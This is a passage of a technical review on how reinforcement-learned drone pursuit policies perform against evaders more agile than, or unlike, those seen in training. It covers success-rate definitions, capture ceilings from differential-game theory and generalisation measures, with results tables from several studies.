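# How learned control policies perform against opponents more agile than those in training

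## Learned controllers, their opponents and the success rate

A control policy is the rule a machine uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Engineers have long written such rules by hand, from geometry and physics. In reinforcement learning, a neural network instead learns the rule by training in simulation. When the task involves an opponent, as a chase does, the simulation has to include one, but the opponent the policy meets in use may be faster, turn harder or behave in a way that never came up in training. Researchers have mostly used small drones chasing one another to study how much worse the policy then does and whether a hand-written rule would do better.

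### A chase in a closed arena

Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026), in *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a pursuer and an evader, both quadrotors (drones with four rotors), in a closed arena. The pursuer carries a rigid circular net and makes a catch when the evader's centre comes close enough to it. Both drones have the same physical abilities, because a single pursuer is unlikely to catch a faster evader. There are two arenas, one measuring 40 by 40 by 14 metres and the other 8 by 8 by 5 metres, about the size of an indoor flight hall.

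Each episode is one chase that starts from random positions and ends with a catch, a crash, an exit from the arena or the end of ten seconds (1,000 steps), whichever comes first. At each step, the pursuer's policy observes its own velocity and orientation, the evader's relative position and velocity, and the distances to the walls and the ground. Its action sets a total thrust and a rate of rotation about each axis. The policy uses only the current observation, with no memory of earlier ones. The observations are exact, so the task does not include spotting and tracking the other drone.

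The simulator computes the effects of the actions and models air drag, motor speeds and transmission delays. Training ran for two billion steps, which took about an hour and a half on one machine but would take some 230 days at the real pace of 100 steps a second. The trained pursuer later flew a real drone against a simulated evader and made seven catches in 28 seconds.

After every step, each drone receives a numerical reward. The pursuer gains reward for catching the evader and loses reward for being far from it, crashing or leaving the arena. The evader's reward is roughly the opposite. Neither drone gains reward when the other crashes, because Gavin and colleagues wanted the drones to learn to chase and flee rather than to make each other crash.

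Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, on average, over an episode. Murphy, in the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), defines the total, or return, as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84, so a quick success beats a slow one. (Control engineers describe the same loop in other words: the agent is the controller, its environment is the plant, and costs take the place of rewards.)

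The training program searches by trial and error, without using any theory of pursuit. It runs 1,024 episodes in parallel and records what the policy observed, the actions it took and the reward it received. It then adjusts the network's settings so that actions that led to more reward than usual become more probable and the rest less probable. A second network, used only during training, estimates the usual reward in each situation. The program then runs new episodes with the changed policy and repeats the process.

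### Where the opponents come from

Training raises a policy's average performance over the episodes the simulator produces, so it does not directly prepare the policy for opponents that never appear in those episodes. Every training set-up therefore has a training range, whether or not the designer chose it deliberately. This is the set of opponents the policy meets, described by their physical limits and behaviour. The physical part of the range concerns agility, meaning how fast an agent can change its motion. In the arena just described, every evader has the same body as the pursuer, so the range includes only one level of agility.

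A designer can script the opponent's behaviour in advance. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) began their pursuers' training against evaders that hover, fly circles or trace figures of eight, with sizes and orientations that vary from episode to episode. Scripting lets the designer know exactly what behaviour the policy has trained against, but the range is narrow, since none of these evaders reacts to the pursuer.

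The alternative is self-play, in which the opponent learns as well. In a symmetrical game the opponent can be a copy of the policy, but the roles in a chase differ, so two networks train against each other. A common method is to freeze one side while the other adapts to it, and then swap them. Nobody chooses the range of opponents, which depends on what each side learns and changes during training. Gavin and colleagues found that the pursuer's return rose as it learned a quick way to catch a still predictable evader, fell steeply once the evader could fly and dodge, and rose again when the pursuer found a new strategy. This cycle repeated several times before the curves levelled off. A policy that trains only against the newest rival can also lose its skill against earlier ones, so some researchers use prioritised fictitious self-play, which keeps a pool of past opponents and draws the hardest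 ones most often.

### Controllers written by hand

To test whether learning helps, researchers run the same chase with a hand-designed controller as the baseline. The simplest is pure pursuit, which always steers towards the target's current position. Against a moving target this ends in a tail-chase, because the target keeps leaving the position the pursuer is flying towards.

Proportional navigation steers a pursuer to head off its target. The pursuer turns in proportion to how fast the line of sight, the imaginary line from pursuer to target, is rotating. It keeps turning until the rotation stops, because two objects that get closer while the bearing between them stays the same will collide. Sailors use the same fact to recognize when another ship is on a collision course. Missiles have used proportional navigation for decades.

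Proportional navigation has a flaw that matters for drones but hardly for missiles, which rarely get a second pass. Pliska, Vrba and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Safe Mid-Air Drone Interception* that the line of sight holds steady when two craft fly directly apart, just as it does on a collision course. A drone that has just missed its target would therefore keep flying away without correcting its course. Their fast-response proportional navigation combines a form of the classical rule with a direct pull towards the target that grows with distance. They compared it with other methods on 100 recorded target paths, with five starting points for each. It took 5.9 seconds on average to reach its first interception attempt, compared with 19.7 seconds for a standard form of proportional navigation and 32.2 for pure pursuit.

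A potential-field controller treats the target as attracting it and the walls as repelling it, adds up the forces and flies in the direction of the sum. Reversing the sign of the opponent's force turns this controller into an evader, which is the standard scripted opponent in this literature because it at least reacts to the pursuer.

Every hand-written pursuit rule suits some opponents better than others. Peregrine falcons, which hunt in the open, steer by proportional navigation. Brighton and Taylor (2019), in *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit*, filmed five Harris' hawks on 50 flights after a lure that zigzagged over a field, and found that a blend of proportional navigation and direct pursuit fitted their paths best. In simulated chases, a strong response to the rotating line of sight caught a gently turning target soonest, but a weak response caught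 the zigzagging lure soonest, because a strong one amplifies every sharp turn and throws the pursuer off course. Engineers' rules have no training range in the strict sense, but they have a similar bias because their adjustable settings are chosen by testing on particular targets. Pliska and colleagues chose most of theirs by results on test paths, and Sánchez Roncero and colleagues tuned their version of the fast-response rule on scripted evaders and never on learned ones.

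A baseline can also lose for reasons that have little to do with pursuit. For example, neither pure pursuit nor fast-response navigation accounts for walls. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) switched to three pursuers against one evader and added a potential-field repulsion from walls and team-mates to the fast-response rule. Against a potential-field evader, the share of episodes in which only pursuers crashed fell from 37.1 to 21.4 percent, and the catch rate rose from 55.0 to 71.9 percent.

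### What counts as a success

The success rate is the share of test episodes in which a policy achieves its task. For a chase, it depends on which endings count as success, and there are at least five: the pursuer catches the evader, time runs out, the pursuer crashes, the evader crashes, or both crash. A single rate doesn't show how often each ending occurred. The same problem arises elsewhere in robotics. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes two policies for a two-armed robot that had similar success rates but different weaknesses. Six of one policy's seven failures came from a single movement, grasping an energy bar.

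In drone pursuit, it is unclear whether an evader's crash should count as a success for the pursuer. Gavin and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each pairing and published how often each outcome occurred, so readers can calculate the success rate with or without these crashes. The table shows results for the small arena, where leaving the arena counts as a crash. Its last column adds the evader's solo crashes to the catches.

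| Evader | Pursuer | Catch (%) | Timeout (%) | Pursuer crashes (%) | Evader crashes (%) | Both crash (%) | Catch or evader crash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field | Pure pursuit | 19.5 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 32.0 | 0.6 | 51.5 |
| Potential field | Fast-response navigation | 19.6 | 1.2 | 42.0 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 56.0 |
| Potential field | Learned | 71.8 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 20.3 | 1.0 | 92.1 |
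| Learned | Pure pursuit | 58.3 | 0.8 | 39.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 58.9 |
| Learned | Fast-response navigation | 37.7 | 0.1 | 59.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 39.0 |
| Learned | Learned | 78.8 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 82.9 |

In the same episodes, the learned pursuer's success rate is higher against the learned evader than against the potential-field evader if only catches count (78.8 versus 71.8 percent), but lower if the evader's crashes also count (82.9 versus 92.1 percent). The order reverses because the potential-field evader crashes in a fifth to a third of all episodes, whichever pursuer is chasing it, while the learned evader seldom crashes. Counting crashes credits the pursuer for its opponent's poor flying, and this credit disappears as opponents improve.

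Counting the evader's solo crashes as successes can also change which pursuers rank higher. In the three-against-one tests by Gavin and Bronz, pursuers using the fast-response rule caught the potential-field evader in 55.0 percent of episodes, while potential-field pursuers caught it in 50.9 percent. The evader crashed on its own in 5.5 percent of episodes against the fast-response pursuers and 15.4 percent against the potential-field pursuers. With those crashes included, the potential-field pursuers have the higher success rate, at 66.3 percent to 60.5 percent.

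Either way of counting an evader's crash can be justified, depending on the mission's aim. If the aim is to end an intrusion, a crash achieves it. But the case for using a net was that it avoids falling debris, and by that standard a crash is a failure. The label "evader crash" also covers both errors that the pursuer forced and errors that would have happened anyway.

Published work uses both conventions, sometimes within one study. Gavin and Bronz leave evader crashes out of the catch rate. To choose practice opponents, however, they use a score of 1 for an evader's crash and 1 − t/τ for a catch at step t of a possible τ, which ranks a crash above any catch. This suits its purpose because it steers practice away from evaders that mostly crash, but it would be a poor measure of pursuit. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues count the evader's exit from the arena as a win for the pursuer in the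 win rates that guide their training. Their flights with real drones show that this choice can change the success rate a lot in a small sample. One pairing of pursuer and evader flew five times, with two captures, two exits by the pursuer and one by the evader. The pursuer succeeded in three of the five flights if the evader's exit counts as a win, and in two if it does not.

The "evade rate" that Gavin and colleagues report includes episodes in which the pursuer crashed. Against pure pursuit in the large arena, the learned evader's rate is 74.6 percent, but timeouts account for only 1.1 percentage points of that. In almost all of its escapes, the pursuer flew out of bounds or into the ground. In the later study by Gavin and Bronz, the evader has to survive the full ten seconds, so the two papers' evade rates are not directly comparable.

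The studies also define a catch differently. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues use no net and require the two drones' centres to come within 10 centimetres in simulation, or 15 on real hardware, where the propeller guards can touch first. Pliska and colleagues require the target to pass through a disc with a radius of two metres, and the pursuer can make repeated attempts within 100 seconds. With their fast-response rule, the pursuer made at least one interception attempt on each of the 100 target paths. The gap between that result and the 37.7 percent in the table reflects a larger catching area, a longer time limit and targets that ignored the pursuer, as well as any difference in skill.

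### Time to catch

Researchers often report how long a catch took. Averaging this time over successful episodes is misleading because it leaves out every chase that the pursuer lost, and those tend to be the hard ones. A weak pursuer that catches only easy opponents, and catches them early, will have a short average capture time.

Gavin and colleagues avoid this by counting every episode that ends without a catch as ten seconds, the time limit. Against the potential-field evader in the small arena, pure pursuit then averages 8.3 seconds and the learned pursuer 4.2. The average over successful episodes alone can be calculated from the published figures. Pure pursuit failed in 80.5 percent of episodes, which contribute 8.05 seconds to its average of 8.29. The remaining 0.24 seconds come from the 19.5 percent that ended in a catch, so those catches took about 1.2 seconds on average. The same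 calculation gives 1.9 seconds for the learned pursuer. Averaging only the successes would therefore make pure pursuit appear faster, even though it made barely more than a quarter as many catches as the learned pursuer.

Statisticians call an observation of this kind right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event happened, so the true time is known only to exceed the limit. Strictly, that describes a timeout but not a crash, because a pursuer still in the air at ten seconds might have made its catch at eleven, while a crashed one could not. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots that place objects, treats a timeout as a time longer than the one observed and a hard failure as an infinite time. It never drops an episode for having no successes. To compute an average, it replaces the infinite time with a cap, much as the drone studies do.

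A capped average depends on the cap, and a higher cap gives failures more weight. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues extended the same simulated chases from 10 to 20 seconds. The catch rate of their main pursuer rose from 43 to 44 percent against learned evaders and from 71 to 74 percent against the potential-field evader, so the extra time produced very few additional catches.

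## What makes an opponent more agile, and what lies outside the training range

A success rate measures how one policy performs against one opponent. An opponent can lower it by being more agile or by being unlike any the policy faced in training. These often occur together, since a faster evader is usually also unfamiliar, but either can occur alone. A policy may never catch a highly agile evader even after long training against it, and may fail against one with little agility that was absent from training.

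### Speed, acceleration, turning and delay

An agent's agility depends on four limits. Its top speed determines the outcome of a long straight run. Its acceleration limit determines how quickly it can gain, lose or redirect speed, and its turn rate is how fast its direction of travel can change. Its reaction delay is the time between a change in the other agent's motion and its own response, including delays in its sensors, computer and motors.

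These limits depend on one another. An agent moving at speed v with a sideways acceleration a turns at a rate of a/v, in a circle of radius v²/a. With 10 m/s² of sideways acceleration, a drone turns in a circle of radius 2.5 metres at 5 m/s and 10 metres at 10 m/s. An evader that gains top speed but not acceleration therefore turns more slowly and in a wider circle at full speed, so it is more agile in one respect and less in another.

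None of these numbers is informative without the pursuer's own. The standard illustration is the homicidal chauffeur problem, which the mathematician Rufus Isaacs devised in 1951. A car chases a pedestrian across an endless, empty plane. The car is faster, but it never slows down and cannot turn more tightly than a certain radius. The pedestrian is slower but can change direction instantly. As *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) recounts, Isaacs asked when the driver can guarantee a catch and when the pedestrian can escape for ever. Let s be the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's. The car can make a catch from every starting position if

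capture radius ÷ turning radius > √(1 − s²) + s·arcsin(s) − 1,

with the angle in radians. For a pedestrian with half the car's speed, the right-hand side is 0.13, so a car with a turning radius of 10 metres needs a capture radius of more than 1.3 metres. For a pedestrian with nine-tenths of its speed, it needs more than 4.4 metres. If the capture radius is smaller, the pedestrian can keep stepping aside as the car bears down, and escapes unless the car starts close enough. Only ratios appear in the condition. If both speeds double and the turning radius stays the same, the winner stays the same too.

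The ratio of speeds also determines how accurately a pursuer has to point at the evader. If the pursuer moves at speed v, with its heading at an angle α from the line to the evader, and the evader flees directly away at speed u, the distance between them shrinks at a rate of v cos α − u. *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies* (Patra, Jha and Hota, 2026) shows that the evader can stop the distance from shrinking whenever the pursuer's heading is off by at least arccos(u/v). That angle is 60 degrees if the evader moves at half the pursuer's speed, but only 26 degrees if it moves at nine-tenths of the pursuer's speed.

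The limit that matters most depends on the kind of body. *Pursuit-Evasion Between a Velocity-Constrained Double-Integrator Pursuer and a Single-Integrator Evader* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) considers a pursuer with a top speed and a maximum acceleration, and an evader that can change its velocity instantly. The pursuer can still catch the evader as long as the pursuer's top speed is higher. Unlike the chauffeur's car, it can brake, so it does not have to overshoot and turn back.

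The direction of approach also matters, because extra speed protects an evader that flees but not one that flies towards its pursuer. *Reinforcement Learning for Angle-Only Intercept Guidance of Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, Furfaro and Linares, 2019) simulates a head-on encounter in which the target flies at 4,000 metres per second and the interceptor at 3,000. However, the interceptor has twice the target's thrust capability, so the speeds alone are a misleading guide to how hard the task is.

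### The same body, flown differently

Opponents with the same physical limits can differ greatly in how hard they are to catch. In the chases that Gavin and colleagues simulated, every evader has the same body as the pursuer. In the larger arena, pure pursuit caught a hovering evader in every episode, the learned evader in 24.6 percent of episodes and the potential-field evader in 15.9 percent. Fast-response navigation caught them in 97.5, 49.2 and 68.8 percent of episodes, respectively. These differences come from how the evader moved and how often the pursuer flew out of bounds in response. The learned evader's moves included steep climbs, dives, sharp turns, and sudden stops followed by a feint. Unfamiliarity with the opponent cannot explain the differences, as it might for a learned policy, because neither pursuit rule was trained.

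How hard an opponent's strategy is to beat depends on the policy it faces. The potential-field evader was the hardest for pure pursuit to catch, while the learned evader was the hardest for fast-response navigation. An opponent can even win through strange play that works only against one particular policy.

A study that reports only an opponent's physical limits therefore leaves out much of what makes it difficult.

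### Captures that no controller could make

Some failures are not evidence of a poor policy, because no controller could have succeeded. This idea comes from the theory of differential games, which Rufus Isaacs developed at the RAND Corporation. A differential game is a contest in continuous time in which both players steer a system that obeys differential equations, such as the positions and velocities in a chase. According to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, Isaacs set out the basic ideas in an internal paper in November 1951, and the theory stayed in RAND papers and memoranda until he published a book in 1965.

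Some of these games are about how long a capture takes. Others, which Isaacs called games of kind, are only about whether it happens. The solution to a game of kind divides the starting positions into a region where the pursuer can force a capture whatever the evader does and a region where the evader can escape whatever the pursuer does. In a review included in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, the statistician John Bather picked out the "neutral barrier" between these regions as particularly interesting.

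The barrier limits success rates. Suppose 30 percent of a test's random starting positions lie on the pursuer's side. No pursuer with that body can then succeed in more than 30 percent of episodes against an evader that plays perfectly. This limit is the attainable ceiling, the highest success rate that any controller with the same body and sensors could reach against a given opponent. The ceiling depends on the opponent's strategy. An evader that plays imperfectly may cross back over the barrier, so the ceiling against it is higher than against a perfect evader with the same limits.

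Patra and colleagues prove that a pursuer with a constant speed and a limited turn rate can always catch a sufficiently slow evader on an open plane, given enough time, whatever the evader's strategy. They calculate the threshold speed using only the pursuer's limits and capture radius. An evader above that speed may still be catchable, because the guarantee requires a turning radius smaller than the capture radius, which is stricter than necessary. In the chauffeur problem, a capture radius of 0.57 turning radii is enough against any evader slower than the pursuer.

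Nobody has an exact solution of this kind for two drones in a walled arena. Isaacs warned in his introduction, which MacTutor reprints in part, that a second player can make such problems enormously harder. Researchers can only bound the ceiling. The best success rate that any controller has achieved on the same test gives a lower bound, and a simplified calculation can sometimes give an upper bound.

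### The effect of a reaction delay

One such calculation starts from *The problem of aiming and evasion* (Isaacs, 1955), which considers a marksman whose information about a moving target arrives late. A target that moves predictably is easy to hit, so it has to randomise its movement, and the problem is to find the probability of a hit when both sides do their best. Even a simple version was difficult to solve. Isaacs found that the marksman has no optimal strategy in it, only strategies that come arbitrarily close to the best possible result. *An Introduction to Evasion Games* (Washburn, 1971) summarises later work on such games, including a limit that the evader can enforce on the probability of being hit.

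The physical core of the problem takes a few lines. Suppose a pursuer is about to reach the point where the evader is heading, and can no longer respond to anything that happens in the last τ seconds. If the evader accelerates sideways at a throughout that time, it ends up ½aτ² away from where it would have been. A pursuer that holds its course misses if this displacement is greater than the capture radius r, which happens once

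a > 2r/τ².

With a capture radius of 0.3 metres and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the threshold is 15 m/s², about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity. Halving the delay to 0.1 seconds quadruples the threshold to 60 m/s², because the threshold varies with the inverse square of the delay. Doubling the capture radius only doubles the threshold, to 30 m/s². Capture radius and delay are both properties of the pursuer, so the same evader can be very easy for one pursuer to catch and nearly impossible for another.

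The pursuer could also guess which way the evader will dodge. An evader that dodges in a random sideways direction ends up somewhere on a circle of radius d = ½aτ². When d is greater than r, the best-placed capture disc covers a fraction arcsin(r/d)/π of that circle. This fraction is one half at evader accelerations just above 15 m/s², 27 percent at 20 m/s², and 17 percent at 30 m/s². No controller can beat these rates on a single pass, whatever its training, if the evader chooses at random. The highest possible capture rate therefore drops abruptly from 100 to 50 percent at 15 m/s², then keeps falling as the acceleration increases.

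Real chases are messier in ways that push in both directions:

- The evader in the calculation knows the moment at which the pursuer can no longer respond. If it dodges earlier, the pursuer can correct, and if it dodges later, it doesn't get as far.
- It also reaches full sideways acceleration at once, whereas a quadrotor has to tilt first. If tilting takes 0.05 seconds and produces no sideways push until it is complete, 0.15 seconds remain and the threshold rises from 15 to 27 m/s².
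- The pursuer's net faces the evader squarely, and its observations have no errors apart from the delay. Relaxing either assumption lowers the ceiling.
- There are no walls to limit the dodge, and there is only one pass.

The number of passes matters a lot for success rates. If each pass has a one-in-six chance of a catch and the passes are independent, five passes give a 60 percent chance of at least one catch. Gavin and colleagues illustrate a chase in which the pursuer misses on its first attempt and succeeds on its second. Greater evader acceleration lowers the pursuer's maximum chance of a catch on each pass, while the evader's speed and the size of the arena affect how many passes the pursuer gets.

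### Two parts of a fall in success

When a policy does worse against a more agile opponent, part of the drop may come from a lower ceiling, meaning the highest success rate any policy could reach with the same hardware. If a policy succeeds in 80 percent of episodes where the ceiling is 90 percent, and in 40 percent against a faster opponent for which the ceiling is 60 percent, its success rate has fallen by 40 points. The lower ceiling accounts for 30 of them. The other 10 come from the policy's shortfall, its distance below the ceiling, which has grown from 10 points to 20. Only those 10 points are a failure of the learned policy to generalise. More or better training could not recover the other 30, but a stronger motor, a wider net or a faster sensor might.

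Conversely, a policy whose success rate stays level against a new opponent may still have generalised badly, if that opponent was easier and a higher success rate was achievable.

Published measures of generalisation rarely separate how difficult a test opponent is from how unfamiliar it is. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review work on policies that face new situations without further training. They describe a common measure, the generalisation gap, which is a policy's average return in training conditions minus its average return in test conditions. They recommend it only as a supplement to test performance. A policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, and the size of the gap may mean little if the rewards in training and testing are not comparable. In a chase, a large gap may show only that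 the test evaders were hard for any pursuer to catch.

### The training range as a distribution

Judging whether a policy failed to generalise requires specifying what it was generalising from. In the formal framework used in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, every episode has a context, which is a set of parameters, such as the strength of gravity or the layout of a level, that stays fixed during the episode and determines how the environment behaves. Training draws contexts from a probability distribution, and the policy learns to maximise its average return over that distribution. Kirk and colleagues leave out problems with several learning agents, but they point out that another agent can be treated mathematically as part of the environment.

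In a chase, the relevant context is the opponent's physical limits and strategy. The training range is the distribution of opponents that the policy met in training, and an opponent lies outside it if opponents of that kind have zero probability in the distribution. This is more exact than a list of minimum and maximum values because it also includes which combinations of values occurred and how often. If a type of opponent appears in one percent of training episodes, even going from always losing to always winning against it raises the average success rate by just one percentage point, so training rewards that improvement very little.

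With self-play, this distribution can be known only from a record of the training run. For the pursuer that Gavin and colleagues trained, the physical part of the distribution is a single point, while the behavioural part includes everything the evader tried, from clumsy early flights to later feints. A policy can lose its skill against earlier opponents, so recent practice against an opponent matters more than having met it at some point in training.

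### Interpolation and extrapolation

Working within the training range is usually called interpolation, which means filling in between known cases, and going beyond it is called extrapolation. Both terms come from statistics. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) applied them to learned policies. It varied physical properties such as mass, length, friction and motor power in six simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop forward.

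Each task had three versions. The default version kept every property at its default value, the random version drew each property at random from an interval around the default, and the extreme version drew it from two intervals, just below and just above that one. For a running robot, the default power setting was 0.90, the random interval ran from 0.70 to 1.10, and the extreme intervals ran from 0.50 to 0.70 and from 1.10 to 1.30. Training and testing on the random version measured interpolation. The extrapolation score combined results from policies trained on the default version and tested on each of the other two, and from policies trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one.

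PPO, the training algorithm that Gavin and colleagues later used for their drones, had an average success rate of 78.2 percent when training and testing both used the default values, 70.6 percent for interpolation and 48.4 percent for extrapolation. Results varied widely between tasks. On the hopping robot, the three figures were 85.5, 39.7 and 10.4 percent. On the pole-balancing task, another algorithm scored 100 percent on interpolation and 93.6 percent on extrapolation.

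These numbers combine the drop caused by harder settings with the drop caused by a policy generalizing poorly. Packer and colleagues note that some settings, such as a very light and long pole, are intrinsically harder, but they did not estimate how well any controller could have done. They also chose the intervals by hand so that a policy trained on the default values would struggle in the middle version and fail in the extreme one. Part of the drop for those policies therefore came from the choice of intervals. The study's lasting contribution was its design, which set training and test conditions by explicit intervals.

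*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes tests that extrapolate along one dimension while interpolating along another. An evader with a top speed inside the training range and an acceleration outside it would be an example.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish properties that have an order, such as speed or mass, from those that are a set of alternatives, such as a game's colour scheme. They expect generalisation to be easiest when interpolating along an ordered property and hardest when extrapolating to an entirely new alternative. This ranking is based on reasoning rather than measurement, but it fits opponents well. Physical limits have an order, so an evader with a top speed of 12 m/s lies between evaders with 10 and 14 m/s. Strategies mostly have no order, so a new one, such as a zigzag, usually does not lie between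 strategies seen in training, such as hovering and flying in circles.

Where contexts can be ordered, being close to the training contexts still helps. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) introduces a method that estimates how the environment would change if the context changed slightly, and uses that estimate to generate extra training data. The estimate is a linear approximation around each training context, so the method helps a policy less as contexts get further from those used in training.

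Papers can call a test "novel" whether it falls inside or outside the training range. Gaudet and colleagues call their test engagements novel because the policy had not experienced those exact parameters, but by the definitions above their tests measure interpolation. They drew the target's acceleration, position and the other conditions from the same intervals in training and testing, and the target always performed the same type of manoeuvre, with random timing.

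### Cases that strain the definition

An opponent can be within the training range and still almost never appear in training. Suppose training draws each of the four limits independently and uniformly from its own interval. An evader in the top tenth of all four will appear in one episode in 10,000, or about 200 times in a run of two million episodes. Testing against that evader is strictly interpolation, but the policy has had very little practice where the task is hardest. Readers can't see this if a paper reports only the ends of each interval.

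New combinations of familiar values are harder to classify. Suppose a pursuer trains against fast, sluggish evaders (20 m/s, with 10 m/s² of acceleration) and slow, nimble ones (5 m/s, with 30 m/s²), and then meets one that is both fast and nimble (20 m/s, with 30 m/s²). The new evader lies outside the training range because the training distribution never produced that combination. Its speed and acceleration each appeared in training, though, and its turning radius at full speed, 13 metres, lies between the 40 metres and 0.8 metres of the other two.

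Kirk and colleagues use the term combinatorial interpolation for a test that combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way. In their example, a policy trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1, and is then tested with both at 0.5. By their own formal definition, however, this test would count as extrapolation, because it falls outside the convex hull of the training conditions (the smallest shape without dents that encloses them all). In a chase, a researcher could use the same ambiguity to describe the most dangerous combination of speed and acceleration as a mild case.

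An opponent that makes a new manoeuvre at a familiar acceleration is outside the training range only in its behaviour, unlike one that is physically stronger. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of situation: those a policy reaches by following its own habits, those that are possible in the training environment but that its habits don't lead to, and those the training environment could never produce. The paper treats the second kind as the counterpart of interpolation and the third as the counterpart of extrapolation. An evader with familiar limits that suddenly reverses creates positions and velocities that could have come up in training, even if they never did, whereas an evader with a higher top speed creates velocities that training could not have produced. But a policy practises only some of the situations that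 are possible in training, and the paper reports that networks trained to play a video game could fail after small, plausible changes to it. This report therefore counts a new manoeuvre as out of range, whatever its acceleration.

Opponents weaker than any in training are also outside the training range, and they are the clearest test of generalisation because greater agility cannot explain a drop in performance. In the larger arena, the learned pursuer that Gavin and colleagues trained caught the learned evader in 66.5 percent of episodes but a hovering one in only 20.7 percent. Pure pursuit, with the same body and the same information about the evader's position and velocity, caught the hovering evader every time, so the best achievable capture rate against it is essentially 100 percent. Because that rate is no lower than the best achievable against the learned evader, the whole drop of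 45.8 points is a failure to generalise. Packer and colleagues' extreme intervals lie on both sides of the training interval for a similar reason.

An evader can also hide whether its agility is within the training range. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the chauffeur problem in which the pursuer doesn't know the evader's top speed and has to estimate it from observation. Its calculations show that from some starting positions the evader can delay capture by moving slowly at first and speeding up later, though from others it gains nothing by holding back. As Patra and colleagues note, the pursuer gains nothing by assuming from the outset that the evader's top speed is close to its own. If a learned pursuer had trained only against slow evaders, such an opponent would be outside the training range from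 the first step, because its top speed is fixed. But until it sped up, the policy's observations could look like those from an ordinary training episode.

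## How success rates change against opponents unlike those in training

Most published tests against unfamiliar opponents change the opponent's behavior but not its physical limits. They measure how well a policy handles a new strategy, but a more agile opponent would also require it to handle greater physical ability. Tests against physically stronger opponents are fewer and smaller.

### Pursuers that trained against one scripted evader

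Success rates fall most steeply in the three-against-one chases that Gavin and Bronz simulated. All four drones have the same physical limits. The arena measures 32 by 32 by 16 metres, and the evader loses reward for leaving a central zone of 12 by 12 by 6 metres, which discourages it from hiding along the walls. Each pursuer runs its own copy of one shared policy. An episode ends if any drone hits the ground or leaves the arena, or if two pursuers collide.

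Gavin and Bronz trained one team of pursuers only against the scripted potential-field evader, then tested it without further training against that evader and four learned ones, with 10,000 episodes for each. The learned evaders had trained against scripted pursuers, the newest version of a learning team, or a stored pool of past teams (prioritised fictitious self-play, PFSP). Of the two PFSP evaders, one could command only its velocity and the other commanded thrust and rotation directly, which allows sharper manoeuvres.

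| Evader | Catch (%) | Timeout (%) | Pursuer crashes (%) | Evader crashes (%) | Both crash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field (the training opponent) | 65.2 | 5.7 | 11.9 | 15.1 | 2.1 |
| Learned against scripted pursuers | 43.9 | 24.2 | 31.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Learned against the newest rivals | 23.0 | 11.9 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Learned by PFSP, velocity commands | 20.2 | 9.8 | 42.6 | 27.0 | 0.4 |
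| Learned by PFSP, thrust and rotation commands | 3.5 | 11.9 | 84.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Pursuers with the same bodies that were themselves trained by PFSP caught the evader in the last row in 88.4 percent of episodes, so physical limits cannot explain the scripted-trained team's low success rate against it. A better policy could have raised that rate by at least 85 percentage points.

The team fails mostly because its pursuers crash. Between the first row and the last, the catch rate falls by 61.7 points and pursuer crashes rise by 72.4, while timeouts rise by only 6.2 and crashes involving the evader fall by 16.9. In more than five out of six episodes against the last opponent, a pursuer flew into the ground, out of bounds or into a teammate before the ten-second limit. The same team crashed in only 11.9 percent of episodes against the scripted evader it trained with, so it had learned to avoid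 crashes only in the situations that evader led it into.

Its pursuit also got worse. In episodes where the pursuer didn't crash, the catch rate fell from 76 percent against the scripted evader to 22 percent against the strongest one. This comparison is rough, since the chases that ended in a crash may have differed from the rest in other ways. With real drones, the kind of failure matters as much as the rate, because a pursuer can try again after running out of time but not after crashing.

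The mix of outcomes differs in the other rows. Against the evader that had trained with scripted pursuers, almost a quarter of the chases ran out of time. The evader with velocity commands crashed on its own in 27.0 percent of episodes. If those crashes count as successes for the pursuers, their success rate against it is 47.2 percent, and it goes from the second-hardest learned evader to the easiest.

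Evaders can overspecialise too. Scripted potential-field pursuers caught the evader that had trained against them in 2.4 percent of episodes. The team that had trained against only its newest rivals caught it in 62.5 percent, and a PFSP team with velocity commands caught it in 70.8 percent. These two teams caught the strongest evader, which has the same body, in only 22.5 and 17.7 percent of episodes, which shows that much better evasion was possible. The strongest pursuers, however, caught the two evaders in 91.3 and 88.4 percent of episodes. Nearly all of the specialised evader's failures against them could be due to the difficulty of escaping these pursuers rather than to overspecialisation, since no evader in the study did much better.

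With 10,000 test episodes, chance shifts each of these rates by about one percentage point at most. This margin doesn't include differences between teams trained in the same way from different random starts.

### A pursuer that rarely catches a stationary target

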